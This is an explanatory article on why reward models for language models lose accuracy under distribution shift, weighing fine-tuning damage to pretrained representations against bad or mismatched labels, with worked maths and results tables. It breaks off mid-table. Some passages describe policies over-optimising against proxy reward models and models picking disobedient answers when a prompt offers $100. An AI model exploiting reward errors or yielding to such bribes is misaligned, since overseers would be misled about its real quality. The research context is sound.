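# Why reward models fail under distribution shift: degraded representations or bad labels

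## Reward models, distribution shift and the two explanations

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number scoring how good the answer is. Training a language model by trial and error takes far more graded answers than people could read, so people compare a manageable number of answers, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and developers use its scores in place of human grades. Developers can also use the scores to pick the best of several answers once the language model is in use. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) set out the general plan of learning a reward function from a user's feedback, then training a policy (the model that acts or answers) to maximise it. They also listed poor performance outside the training distribution among the known problems of machine learning,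 and thought it relevant to the plan but not fatal to it.

A reward model that ranks answers well on held-out examples from its own dataset will still often do much worse on someone else's. One explanation is that the model has poor representations, the vectors (hidden states) that it computes from a text and uses to score it. They may have been poor from the start, or training may have degraded them. The other explanation is that the labels were wrong or followed a standard that the new dataset does not share. Developers need better base models or gentler training if the representations are at fault, but should spend the money on annotation if the labels are.

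### How developers build a reward model

A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, a network that has learned to predict the next word across a large body of text. The last layer of this network turns the final hidden state into probabilities for the next word. Developers replace that layer with a reward head, a small layer that turns the same hidden state into a single score. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind the early assistant InstructGPT, did this with a 6-billion-parameter model that had first learned from human demonstrations. The new head usually begins with random weights, so its scores are meaningless before training.

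The reward model then learns from preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one. OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time, which is efficient because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

To connect scores with labels, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x, y⁺ for the answer with the winning label and y⁻ for the other. The model's probability that y⁺ is the better answer is

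P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any difference in scores to a probability between 0 and 1. The loss on the pair is −log P(y⁺ beats y⁻), and training adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss.

Suppose the two answers score 1.5 and 0.5, and the label favours the first. The difference is 1, the probability of the labelled winner is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the label favours the second answer instead, the probability of the labelled winner drops to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. The pull on the score difference also grows, from 0.27 to 0.73, because the slope of the loss equals one minus the probability of the labelled winner. So the pairs that pull hardest are those on which the model and the label disagree, whether the model or the labeller made the mistake.

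The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. Success is usually measured by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the labelled winner gets the higher score; random guessing gets 50%. The loss contains no term for why an answer is better, so any feature that separates winners from losers in the training pairs will lower it.

Fine-tuning continues to train the pretrained weights on this new loss, so the representations change along with the head. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so that the network computes with W + BA. The rank is the number of columns in B. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a rank of 16 means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA also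 changes the representations, because the correction alters the hidden states even though it has few parameters.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes scalar reward models from generative ones, which write out a verdict, and implicit ones, which derive a reward from a language model's own output probabilities. The scalar kind suits this question best because its representation and head are easy to examine separately.

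In weak-to-strong training, a stronger model learns from labels that a weaker model produced. Researchers devised the scheme to study how people might supervise models more capable than themselves, but it also shows what happens when the labels get worse while the strong model and the source dataset stay fixed. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, split a dataset's training pairs in half and trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the original, or gold, labels of one half. This weak teacher then assigned each pair in the other half a probability rather than a hard label. An 8-billion-parameter student learned only from those weak labels, while a second model of the same size learned from gold labels and served as a ceiling.

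### What changes when the distribution shifts

The source is the dataset a reward model is trained on, and a target is a different dataset used to test it. In-distribution accuracy is the model's accuracy on held-out source pairs, and out-of-distribution accuracy is its accuracy on a target. "Distribution shift" means any difference between source and target. At least four kinds of difference tend to occur together: new prompts, new styles of answer, new labellers, and answers from a policy optimised against the reward model.

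In an early experiment, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) took a reward model for English summaries and translated the prompts (the texts to summarise), the answers (the summaries) or both into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy was 72.3% with everything in English, 70.3% with translated prompts, 65.7% with translated answers and 64.4% with both. Each translated pair kept its old label, so a change in the standard for judging summaries cannot explain the drop, though machine translation may have blurred the difference between some summaries. LeVine and colleagues also scrambled the words, and accuracy fell less than they expected even when the prompts were completely random. The model could still rank summaries without an intact text, so it was presumably scoring something other than faithfulness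 to the text.

New labellers alone seem to reduce accuracy less. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's researchers divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on data from four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% on the training labellers' preferences and 69.6% on the held-out group's. But all the labellers worked on one project under the same instructions. Labellers on a different project, with a different idea of a good answer, could easily disagree more.

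Optimised answers are a harder case because the reward model learns from a fixed set of pairs, while the policy moves towards whatever scores highly, including answers unlike any in that set. If the reward model scores some of those answers too high, optimisation will tend to find them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold" reward model as the ground truth and tracked the gap between its scores and those of the proxy used for optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Beyond a certain amount of optimisation, true performance can level off or decline.

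Most tests of transfer do not isolate any of these. Le and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the gold labels of HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness, and tested it on Anthropic Helpful, another such dataset. The average preferred answer is 389 tokens (words or pieces of words) long in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. The labelling also differs, with graded preferences in the first and a plain choice between two answers in the second. The model scored 79.3% in-distribution and 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, a drop of 18.3 points. The same model trained on Anthropic Helpful itself reached only 72.6% there, so 6.7 of those points reflect how hard it is to score well on that dataset. The other 11.6 come from having trained on HelpSteer3 instead, which is also much the smaller dataset.

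A bigger shift does not always do more harm. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 shifts and tested reward models made from LLaMA, an openly released family of language models. In one extreme shift, a 30-billion-parameter model trained to judge Python programs judged answers about US history with 84% accuracy. Other shifts were designed to mislead the models. In one of these, models trained on ordinary instructions favoured plainly disobedient answers when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying. Across the targets, the 30-billion-parameter model picked the right answer 66% of the time and the answer that was more predictable to the pretrained model 70% of the time, so its choices matched ordinary-looking text more often than they matched instruction-following.

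Clymer and colleagues tested whether the model was unable to tell the answers apart by fine-tuning it on up to 650 examples from each target, or from a cleaned version of that target. Accuracy came close to 100% on most targets, so in most cases the model either could already tell the answers apart or needed only a few hundred examples to learn how. They concede that even this little training could have taught the model something new.

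More recent tests still find weaknesses. On *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which uses mostly previously unseen prompts, models scored about 20 points lower than on the widely used original RewardBench. Part of that drop comes from the format, because models must pick the one right answer out of four, which lowers chance performance from 50% to 25%. *RMGAP* (2026) tailored its prompts to users with different tastes and found that the best of 24 reward models chose the right answer 49.27% of the time. Beyond chat, *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scored the progress of software agents in text-based environments and found that the error of supervised reward models more than doubled in unfamiliar domains.

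### The versions of each explanation

"Bad representations" and "bad labels" each cover several distinct claims. A hypothetical case helps separate them. A reward model is trained on pairs of answers to health questions, and on some target distribution it fails to rank the medically accurate answer first.

The pretrained model may never have represented the relevant fact. If nothing in its hidden states distinguishes a safe dose from a dangerous one, no reward head can score the two differently. Alternatively, the pretrained model may have represented the fact, and fine-tuning made it harder to use. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) propose this second explanation for reward models in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, drawing on a theoretical result that a randomly initialised head can distort pretrained features during fine-tuning. Both explanations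 are representational, but fixing the first problem requires a different model, while different training is enough to fix the second.

Label noise consists of errors by the dataset's own standard. These may be random slips, or they may follow a pattern, as when annotators choose the more confident answer whenever they cannot check the facts. Label mismatch is a conflict between two standards, and it can occur even when annotators make no errors. For example, the source's annotators may reward thoroughness while the target's reward brevity.

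A label-based explanation has to account for the drop in accuracy between source and target, since bad labels should hurt accuracy on the source as well. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) treats incorrect or ambiguous pairs and poor generalisation to new distributions as two separate problems. Patterned errors provide the most direct link between them. If the held-out source pairs contain the same errors as the training pairs, a model that has learned the pattern is marked correct for reproducing it on the source, but not on a target with better labels. Part of the apparent collapse then comes from an inflated source score. Label mismatch works in much the same way, except that neither set of labels is wrong.

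A third possibility is that the reward model has learned a shortcut. Suppose that every label is correct and the representations are excellent, but the accurate answers in the source are also the longer ones. Length then predicts the labels as well as accuracy does, and the Bradley–Terry loss does not favor one over the other, so the model may rely on length. Clymer and colleagues built a shift of this kind, in which every preferred answer was the shorter one in the source and the longer one in the target.

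These versions make different predictions about what happens when someone improves the labels alone, or the model alone.

| If the cause is | Better labels, same model | Better model, same labels |
|---|---|---|
| A feature missing from the pretrained model | Little gain | Large gain, provided the new model has the feature |
| A feature degraded by fine-tuning | Little gain, unless the bad labels drove the damage | Gain from gentler training of the same base model |
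| Random label errors | Gain on source and target | Some gain, if the new model fits the errors less |
| Patterned label errors | Gain on the target; possibly a lower score on source tests that keep the errors | Little gain, or a loss if the new model fits the pattern more closely |
| A different labelling standard | No gain from correcting mistakes; gain from relabelling to the target's standard | No gain where the standards conflict |
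| A shortcut | No gain from rechecking labels; gain from new pairs that break the correlation | Depends on which feature the new model picks up more readily |

The two causes may not act separately, which would make the predictions harder to test. Le and colleagues suggest that training on weak labels moves a strong model's representations towards features specific to the source. Bad labels would then cause the failure by degrading the representation, and either cleaning the labels or protecting the representation could recover some of the loss.

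Real interventions also tend to change several things at once. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue that open reward models are brittle mainly because their preference data is narrow, labelled by machine or poorly checked. They trained a model on 26 million curated pairs, and it averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, against 69.1 for an earlier Skywork model built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama base. Such a large gain on the same base counts against the idea that the base lacked the necessary features. It is much weaker evidence that wrong labels were the problem, because the new data also brought different prompts, different answers and far more pairs, any of which could have stopped the model from relying on a shortcut.

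## How fine-tuning can degrade pretrained representations

Fine-tuning can make a model worse on unfamiliar inputs even when every label is correct. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which freezes the network and trains only the head. Researchers already knew that full fine-tuning usually gives better in-distribution accuracy, but Kumar and colleagues found that it can give worse accuracy out-of-distribution, and they proved why for a network simple enough to analyse. Yang and colleagues based their account of reward models on this theoretical result.

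### Why the features change unevenly

The network in the proof computes f(x) = vᵀBx. The matrix B turns an input x, a list of d numbers, into k features, and the head v combines the features into one output. Pretraining supplies B, while v starts at random values or at zero. Training minimises the squared error on a set of source examples.

If the output on one example x is off by an amount e, the gradient of the squared error with respect to B is 2e·vxᵀ. Multiplying this gradient by any direction u perpendicular to x gives zero, because xᵀu = 0. The update therefore doesn't change Bu, the features of an input pointing along u. Over the whole training set, features change in the directions that the training inputs span and stay the same in every direction perpendicular to them. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

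The head is a single vector that the model applies to every input, so it cannot change for only some of them. Training fits it to the altered features in the directions the training data covers, and the model then applies it to features in the other directions, which have not changed.

The head and the features generally cannot both end up in the right place, because their movements are tied together. If training proceeds in infinitely small steps (gradient flow), the quantity vvᵀ − BBᵀ never changes, so the head can move far only if the features do too. A random head usually starts far from the correct one. If it stays far away, the model errs on uncovered inputs, whose features have not changed and still require the correct head. If it gets close, the features must have changed substantially in the covered directions, and the model errs there instead.

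Kumar and colleagues turn this dilemma into a lower bound on L, the mean squared error on the target distribution:

√L ≥ √σ_min · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ]

Here σ_min measures how much the target inputs vary in the direction where they vary least, θ is the largest angle between the pretrained features and the uncovered directions, and w\* is the true function. The two most important terms are φ, which measures how far the starting head is from the correct one, and ε, the error in the pretrained features. The bound is uninformative if the head starts out correct, which makes φ zero, or if the pretrained features are so poor that ε outweighs the other terms. Otherwise it holds throughout training, so stopping early does not avoid it.

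The proof assumes that the training inputs span fewer than d − k directions and that the target contains inputs outside that span. To compare fine-tuning with linear probing, Kumar and colleagues also assume that the same function gives the exact output for source and target inputs, which rules out label noise and label mismatch. Under these assumptions, linear probing on perfect features has no target error, while fine-tuning always has some. When the features are slightly wrong, fine-tuning has lower source error than linear probing because it can correct the features for source inputs.

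### A worked example

Suppose the true reward of an answer is x₁ + x₂, where x₁ might be its accuracy and x₂ its clarity. The model's score is v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where b₁ and b₂ are the feature weights and v is the head. The model starts at b₁ = b₂ = 1 and v = 0.2, so its feature weights are correct but its head is five times too small. Fine-tuning then uses squared loss on the single input x = (1, 0), whose correct reward is 1.

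Since x₂ is zero in the training data, the gradient for b₂ is zero and b₂ stays at 1. Both b₁ and v grow. Gradient flow conserves b₁² − v², which starts at 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, and training stops once vb₁ = 1. Solving the two equations gives v ≈ 0.793 and b₁ ≈ 1.261. The trained model computes x₁ + 0.793x₂, which is correct on the training input but undervalues clarity everywhere else.

If the first answer in a test pair is 0.9 worse on x₁ and 1 better on x₂, the true reward difference is +0.1, so the first answer should rank higher. The model computes a difference of −0.9 + 0.793 = −0.107 and ranks the second answer higher, even though every label was correct and the pretrained features contained everything the model needed. If training had adjusted only the head, v would have risen from 0.2 to 1 with both features intact, and the model would have computed the correct difference of +0.1.

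However, only fairly close comparisons go wrong, because the preference flips only if x₁ falls by between 0.793 and 1 for each unit gained on x₂. The example also makes the untrained model look unrealistically good. It ranks every pair correctly because multiplying all the scores by 0.2 preserves their order, but a randomly initialised reward head would not preserve that order.

Reward models use the Bradley–Terry loss rather than squared error, but the first step of the argument still holds. In a linear reward model, the gradient for B is a multiple of v(x⁺ − x⁻)ᵀ, so features change only in directions in which the two answers of some training pair differ. The Bradley–Terry loss may do more damage than squared error, because it keeps falling as the gap between the winner's and loser's scores widens and so never reaches a minimum. If the training pair in the example differed by (1, 0), b₁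 would keep growing throughout training while b₂ stayed at 1, and the model's score would slowly come to depend on x₁ alone.

### Fitting the head first

The role of φ in the bound suggests training the head on frozen features before fine-tuning everything. In the worked example, this brings the head to v = 1, where the loss is zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues prove that this method works when the pretrained features are perfect. They could not prove it for imperfect features, so they tested it experimentally.

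The experiments used ten distribution shifts in image classification. In one, networks were trained to recognise objects in sketches and then tested on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same kinds of object.

| Method | Average accuracy, in-distribution | Average accuracy, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

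On the sketches, fine-tuning's out-of-distribution accuracy fell to 55.5%, while linear probing reached 79.7%. Overfitting does not explain the gap. Even when Kumar and colleagues used target data to choose the best time to stop training, fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

They also measured how far the features moved on one dataset of animal pictures. Fine-tuning shifted the features of source images by 0.0188 on average and those of target images by 0.0167. Fitting the head first cut both shifts to roughly a twentieth of those values. The source features moved more, as the linear theory predicts, but only slightly. The theory also predicts that features not covered by the fine-tuning data do not move at all, which did not hold in this real network.

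Fine-tuning did better than linear probing when the theory's conditions did not hold. On a target collected to replicate the source closely, fine-tuning scored 92.3% and linear probing 82.7%. With a weaker pretrained network on the animal pictures, fine-tuning scored 71% out-of-distribution and linear probing 66%. So distortion should hurt a reward model when its pretrained features are already good for judging answers and the target is far from the source. It is not obvious that a language model's features meet the first condition, since pretraining trains it to predict text rather than grade it.

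### A frozen reward model against a fine-tuned one

Yang and colleagues compared three reward models built from Gemma 2B, a small open language model. The first had a frozen backbone (everything below the head), the second had ordinary fine-tuning through LoRA, and the third used their own method, the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM). They trained the models on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference pairs. They then tested them on HHH-Alignment, which covers judgements of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers.

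| Training pairs | Model | Unified-Feedback (source) | HHH-Alignment (target) | MT-Bench (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Fine-tuned | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Fine-tuned | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
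| 400,000 | Fine-tuned | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

With 8,000 pairs, the fine-tuned model scored 3.9 points higher than the frozen model on the source distribution and 3.7 points lower on HHH-Alignment, the same pattern Kumar and colleagues found in images. Yang and colleagues take this as confirmation that fine-tuning distorts the features, but the evidence is thin. The two models tie on MT-Bench, the comparison has no error bars, and the frozen model also had a more complex, nonlinear head.

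With 40,000 pairs, the fine-tuned model overtakes the frozen one on HHH-Alignment, and with 400,000 it leads by 7 points. This is consistent with the theory, since more data should cover more directions. But freezing the backbone also limits how much the model can gain from more data. Each training pair moves the linear head by a multiple of h⁺ − h⁻, the difference between the hidden states of the two answers, so the score of a new answer changes only to the extent that its own hidden state aligns with that difference. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) concludes that generalisation then depends largely on the structure of the pretrained hidden states. That would explain why the frozen model's source accuracy barely changes between 8,000 and 400,000 pairs.

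Fine-tuning may damage some features and build others, so comparing frozen and fine-tuned models measures only the net effect. A fine-tuned model can perform better overall even if fine-tuning damaged some of its features.

### How GRM protects the hidden states

GRM tries to get the building without the damage. It keeps the language model's original next-word layer next to the new reward head, and both read the same hidden states. Training minimises

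(1 − α)·L_reward + α·L_text,

where L_reward is the Bradley–Terry loss, L_text is a text-generation loss and α is 0.01 by default. In its simplest version L_text is −log σ(β log π(y⁺|x)), with π(y⁺|x) the probability that the next-word layer gives to the preferred answer and β = 0.1. If the reward loss bent the hidden states until the next-word layer could no longer predict good answers from them, this second term would rise and push back. It does not tie the hidden states to their old values. They can move as long as they remain usable for writing text.

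GRM beat ordinary fine-tuning in every column of the table. On HHH-Alignment, it gained 6.8 points with 8,000 preference pairs, 8.4 with 40,000 and 6.4 with 400,000. Yang and colleagues also tried text losses based on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. When trained on 400,000 pairs, these did about as well as the simple version, but they did worse on 40,000. A larger GRM, with all 8 billion parameters trained, scored 87.0 on RewardBench, compared with 84.7 for an earlier model trained from the same base on the same data.

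GRM kept its advantage when the reward models were used for optimisation. Yang and colleagues trained reward models on 20,000 pairs labelled by a separate gold reward model, used them to pick the best of up to 405 answers, and scored the picks with the gold model. With 7-billion-parameter reward models, the answers picked by GRM had an average gold score of 1.5, compared with 0.5 for those picked by the ordinary model.

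Yang and colleagues then flipped 25% of the training labels at random, a rate in line with earlier estimates of the noise in human preference data. Most of the other reward models now led to worse over-optimisation than before, with gold scores falling as the reward models' own scores rose. Under GRM, the gold score peaked above 1.0 and did not drop much afterwards. GRM avoided much of the harm without correcting any of the flipped labels. We would expect this if wrong labels harm a model by changing its hidden states to fit individual mistakes, but we would also expect it from any method that makes mistakes harder to memorise. Random flips are also the easiest noise to resist, since they contain no pattern for the model to learn, and Yang and colleagues warn that synthetic noise may not resemble real noise.

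### Distortion, or just regularisation?

Regularisation constrains a model to keep it from fitting its training data too closely. Many forms of it improve generalisation for reasons unrelated to pretrained features, so GRM's success is weaker evidence than it seems that fine-tuning distorts those features.

The best evidence that preservation matters comes from a variant in which Yang and colleagues computed the text loss on ordinary pretraining text (web pages, books and scientific papers) instead of preferred answers. This text carries no information about which answers people prefer. With 400,000 pairs, the variant scored 79.2 on HHH-Alignment, almost level with GRM's 79.8 and far above the ordinary model's 73.4. With 40,000 pairs, it scored 74.5, a gain about half as large as GRM's. Keeping the hidden states fit for general text therefore seems to help by itself, and using preferred answers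 helps further when there is less data.

Generic constraints worked less well. Label smoothing, which penalises overconfident predictions, lowered HHH-Alignment accuracy at both 40,000 and 400,000 pairs. GRM's more elaborate reward head doesn't explain its gains, since a version with a plain linear head, trained on 40,000 pairs, still raised the RewardBench average from 64.5 to 69.5 for the 2-billion-parameter model and from 68.2 to 78.3 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

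An ensemble of three ordinary reward models, with their scores averaged, reached 76.8 on HHH-Alignment with 400,000 pairs, achieving more than half of GRM's gain even though nothing protected the features of any of the three. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added a different constraint to GRM. It encourages similar scores for an answer cut off at one word and at the next when the next word was likely, and is unrelated to preserving pretrained features. It raised the RewardBench average from 73.0 to 75.8 with 40,000 pairs and from 73.2 to 75.7 with 400,000. The paper's rerun of GRM at 40,000 pairs scored 3.5 points above the figure Yang and colleagues reported, so differences of a few points between such methods deserve some caution.

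GRM improved accuracy on both the source and the targets. Gains on both are sometimes a sign that the ordinary model was overfitting, but they do not refute the distortion account, because fitting the head first also improved both in image models. Yang and colleagues report accuracy and gold scores, but do not report how far the hidden states moved or whether useful features became harder to read. Their results fit the distortion account well, but establish only that this kind of regularisation helps.

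### What happens to the hidden states

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) later examined the hidden states directly in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. A score is the product of the head vector's length, the hidden state's length, and the cosine of the angle between them. In models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, reward training widened the score gaps between winning and losing answers mainly by changing the representation. The head's length stayed close to its starting value of 1 throughout training, while the distance between the hidden states of winning and losing answers grew steadily and became more variable.

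This fits one side of the dilemma that Kumar and colleagues described, although it seems to conflict with the linear theory, in which the head and features grow together. When the head stays close to its random starting point, fine-tuning changes the features of the training data to suit it, but nothing guarantees that the features of other inputs will change in the same way.

Hong and colleagues argue that the uneven lengths of the hidden states are the main source of failure on new data. To test this, they used a gold reward model and 51,200 training examples with answers from 17 language models. On unseen prompts with answers from the same 17 models, an ordinary reward model's rankings agreed with the gold model's at a Kendall's τ of 0.705 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none). When the answers also came from unseen models, τ fell to 0.587. Adding a penalty on the squared average of the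 scores in each training batch made hidden-state lengths more consistent between familiar and unfamiliar data, and improved agreement with the gold model in all their test conditions. As they had predicted, a loss designed to widen the score gaps further did worse than the ordinary one.

Their measurements of effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions that a set of hidden states uses, also fit the idea of distortion rather well. For an 8-billion-parameter reward model with ordinary training, effective rank was 23.3 on the training data and 33.8 on a separate benchmark, RM-Bench. With the penalty, it was 33.5 and 33.6. Ordinary training had apparently squeezed the training data into fewer dimensions and affected unfamiliar data much less.

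It is still unclear what the penalty does. It acts on scores, not hidden states, and as written it pushes every score in a batch by the same amount, so it is not obvious why it should limit outliers in particular. Dividing out the size of the scores targets the supposed cause more directly, but it did worse than ordinary training everywhere. The penalty's benefit was also not general. At its strongest setting, it raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs from 47.8% to 55.7% but lowered it on the easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%, leaving the overall score at 70.0 instead of 70.1. Hong and colleagues defend this tradeoff by arguing that hard-pair accuracy best predicts how good a policy the reward model will produce.

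The distance between two answers' hidden states also affects how much a model learns from their label. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai et al., 2025) showed that the Bradley–Terry gradient for the head has size (1 − p)·‖h⁺ − h⁻‖, where p is the model's probability for the labelled winner and h⁺ and h⁻ are the hidden states of the winner and loser. If those states are nearly identical, even a correct label produces only a tiny update when the model ranks the answers the wrong way round. On RewardBench the closest pairs were those about reasoning, where a correct solution and a flawed one may differ by a single step. Dividing each pair's loss by its distance relative to a running average raised accuracy on reasoning by more than 5%.

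Drift in a model's representations is not harmful in itself. Le and colleagues found that drift in their weak-to-strong models was concentrated in the middle and final layers, and that a moderate penalty on drift worked better than a heavy one.

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the worked example. They fine-tuned the Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2 on 1,000 pairs of medical answers. Both answers in each pair gave sound advice, and the politer one was labelled as better. Before this training, the model scored the sound answer higher than the harmful one in all 799 test pairs, which covered medicine and seven other fields. Afterwards, it scored the harmful answer higher in 9.5% of them. The average angle between the hidden states of sound and harmful answers had shrunk from 27.6° to about 4°, and the average score gap from 37 points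 to 3. The reward head had hardly changed, although it was not frozen.

No label in that training set was wrong, and none favoured harmful advice. The head was already trained, so a random head cannot be the cause, and fitting the head first would not obviously have helped. Puri and Prakash also included a small penalty that pulls average scores towards zero, which may account for some of the shrinkage. When they instead labelled harmful medical answers as better, the angle shrank just as much, to 3.5°, but the model preferred the harmful answer in 87.6% of the test pairs. Narrow training alone pushed the two kinds of answer close together and reduced accuracy somewhat, but the model's preference reversed only when the labels were bad.

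## What changes when the labels stay the same and the model differs

Puri and Prakash changed the labels but kept the same model. The reverse experiment is to train different models on the same preference pairs. Since the labels are the same, label quality alone cannot explain any disagreement between the resulting reward models.

### Llama, Gemma and the greatest thing ever

A reward model outputs only scores, but researchers can have it score every possible one-word answer to a question about values. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, did this with ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama 3 and the others on Google's Gemma 2. They used 54 questions, half variants of "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half about the worst thing. They ranked the answers by score and used a dictionary from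 psychology to identify words of agency, which concern individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and words of communion, which concern relationships (love, family, friendship).

When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, so the preferences depended on the question. The average rankings differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d), a medium effect. The models also differed at the top of the rankings, which matters most for a policy trained to maximise the score. On average, the ten highest-scoring words included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models.

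Those ten models came from several developers and were trained on different data, so the effect sizes do not isolate the effect of the base model. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork preference dataset, the gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,578 training steps, but it remained through the end of training. When they trained on subsets of Unified-Feedback, more data shrank the gap, and it took about 100,000 pairs or more to bring Llama and Gemma close together. In an exploratory run with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 as a third base model, the lean towards communion was even stronger than Gemma's, and 106,000 pairs did not close the gap with Llama.

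The difference predates reward training. When Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that the original language models gave to the same words, they found the same split, both in the versions tuned to follow instructions and in the purely pretrained ones. They also compared the two models across their whole shared vocabulary. If p is the probability that Gemma gives a word and q the probability that Llama gives it, their measure is

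½(p + q)(log q − log p).

Using the log-ratio as the reward to optimise Gemma would turn it into Llama. The weight in front removes words that neither model would produce. Among 85,517 tokens, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second to last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of different sizes, and the gap mostly grew with size.

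It is less clear how a preference in word probabilities gets into the scores, because developers remove the next-word layer when they attach the reward head. Presumably the hidden states carry it. Few preference pairs provide much evidence about whether love is greater than freedom, and where the labels provide none, the score has to come from what the model learned before reward training. This is a real effect of the base model under distribution shift, but it does not reduce accuracy, since neither answer is correct.

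The result also complicates the case for protecting pretrained features. GRM, the method of Yang and colleagues, keeps the hidden states usable for predicting text, and the two models' split between love and freedom is a difference in how they predict text. GRM's penalty protects whatever helps prediction, whether or not it should influence a reward. Christian and colleagues found a large gap between Llama-based and Gemma-based GRM models even after more than 630,000 preference pairs, several times the amount that had nearly closed the gap under ordinary training. They call it only "conceivable" that the regularisation is responsible, and they had no ordinary reward model trained on the same 630,000 pairs for comparison. Still, a method that preserves pretrained representations seems unlikely to reliably remove their biases.

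### Two ways to read a score from one model

Llama and Gemma differ in architecture, size, vocabulary and training text, so swapping one for the other changes a great deal at once. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* reports a much narrower change. An explicit reward model is the kind described so far. An implicit one has no reward head and computes

r(x, y) = β · ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

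where π is the language model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of its starting state and β is a constant. Researchers can train both kinds from the same language model, on the same pairs, with the same Bradley–Terry loss. Earlier work had found that implicit models usually generalise worse, and nobody had a good explanation.

The proposed explanation is based on how one training step changes the score of an answer the model has not seen. With frozen hidden states, the words of an answer affect an explicit model's update only through those states. In an implicit model, the change is a sum over pairs of words, one from the new answer and one from the training answer. Each pair contributes the similarity of the hidden states before the two words, multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2. The coefficient is positive if the words are identical. If they differ, it can be negative, and tends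 to be when each word would have been likely in the other's place. Training the model to favour "yes" can therefore lower the score of "sure". The probabilities of all possible next words must sum to 1, so making one word more likely can make its close substitutes less likely.

A theorem makes the contrast exact in a simple case where hidden states are frozen, answers are one token long, both kinds of model can fit the training set perfectly, and test answers never appear in training. The next-word layer has one row of weights per token, and a training pair changes only the rows of its own two answers. The rows for unseen tokens never change, so the implicit model gives both answers in a test pair the same reward, and its accuracy stays at 50% however long training runs. The explicit model's head converges in direction to the separator that divides winners from losers in the training data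 by the widest margin. It will eventually rank correctly every test pair that this separator ranks correctly, which could be all of them or very few, depending on how well the pretrained hidden states line up with the preference.

Real answers are longer than the theorem assumes, and real training changes the hidden states, so a controlled experiment tested the prediction with every weight trainable. The winning answers, such as "A truthful reply is yes", agreed with a statement, and the losing ones disagreed. Both kinds of model ranked the original answers perfectly. On rewordings such as "My response would be certainly", the explicit models still scored 100%, while the implicit ones scored about 2%. The implicit models' score is far below the theorem's 50%, but negative coefficients would produce such a result.

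They then trained on ordinary data, averaging over six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
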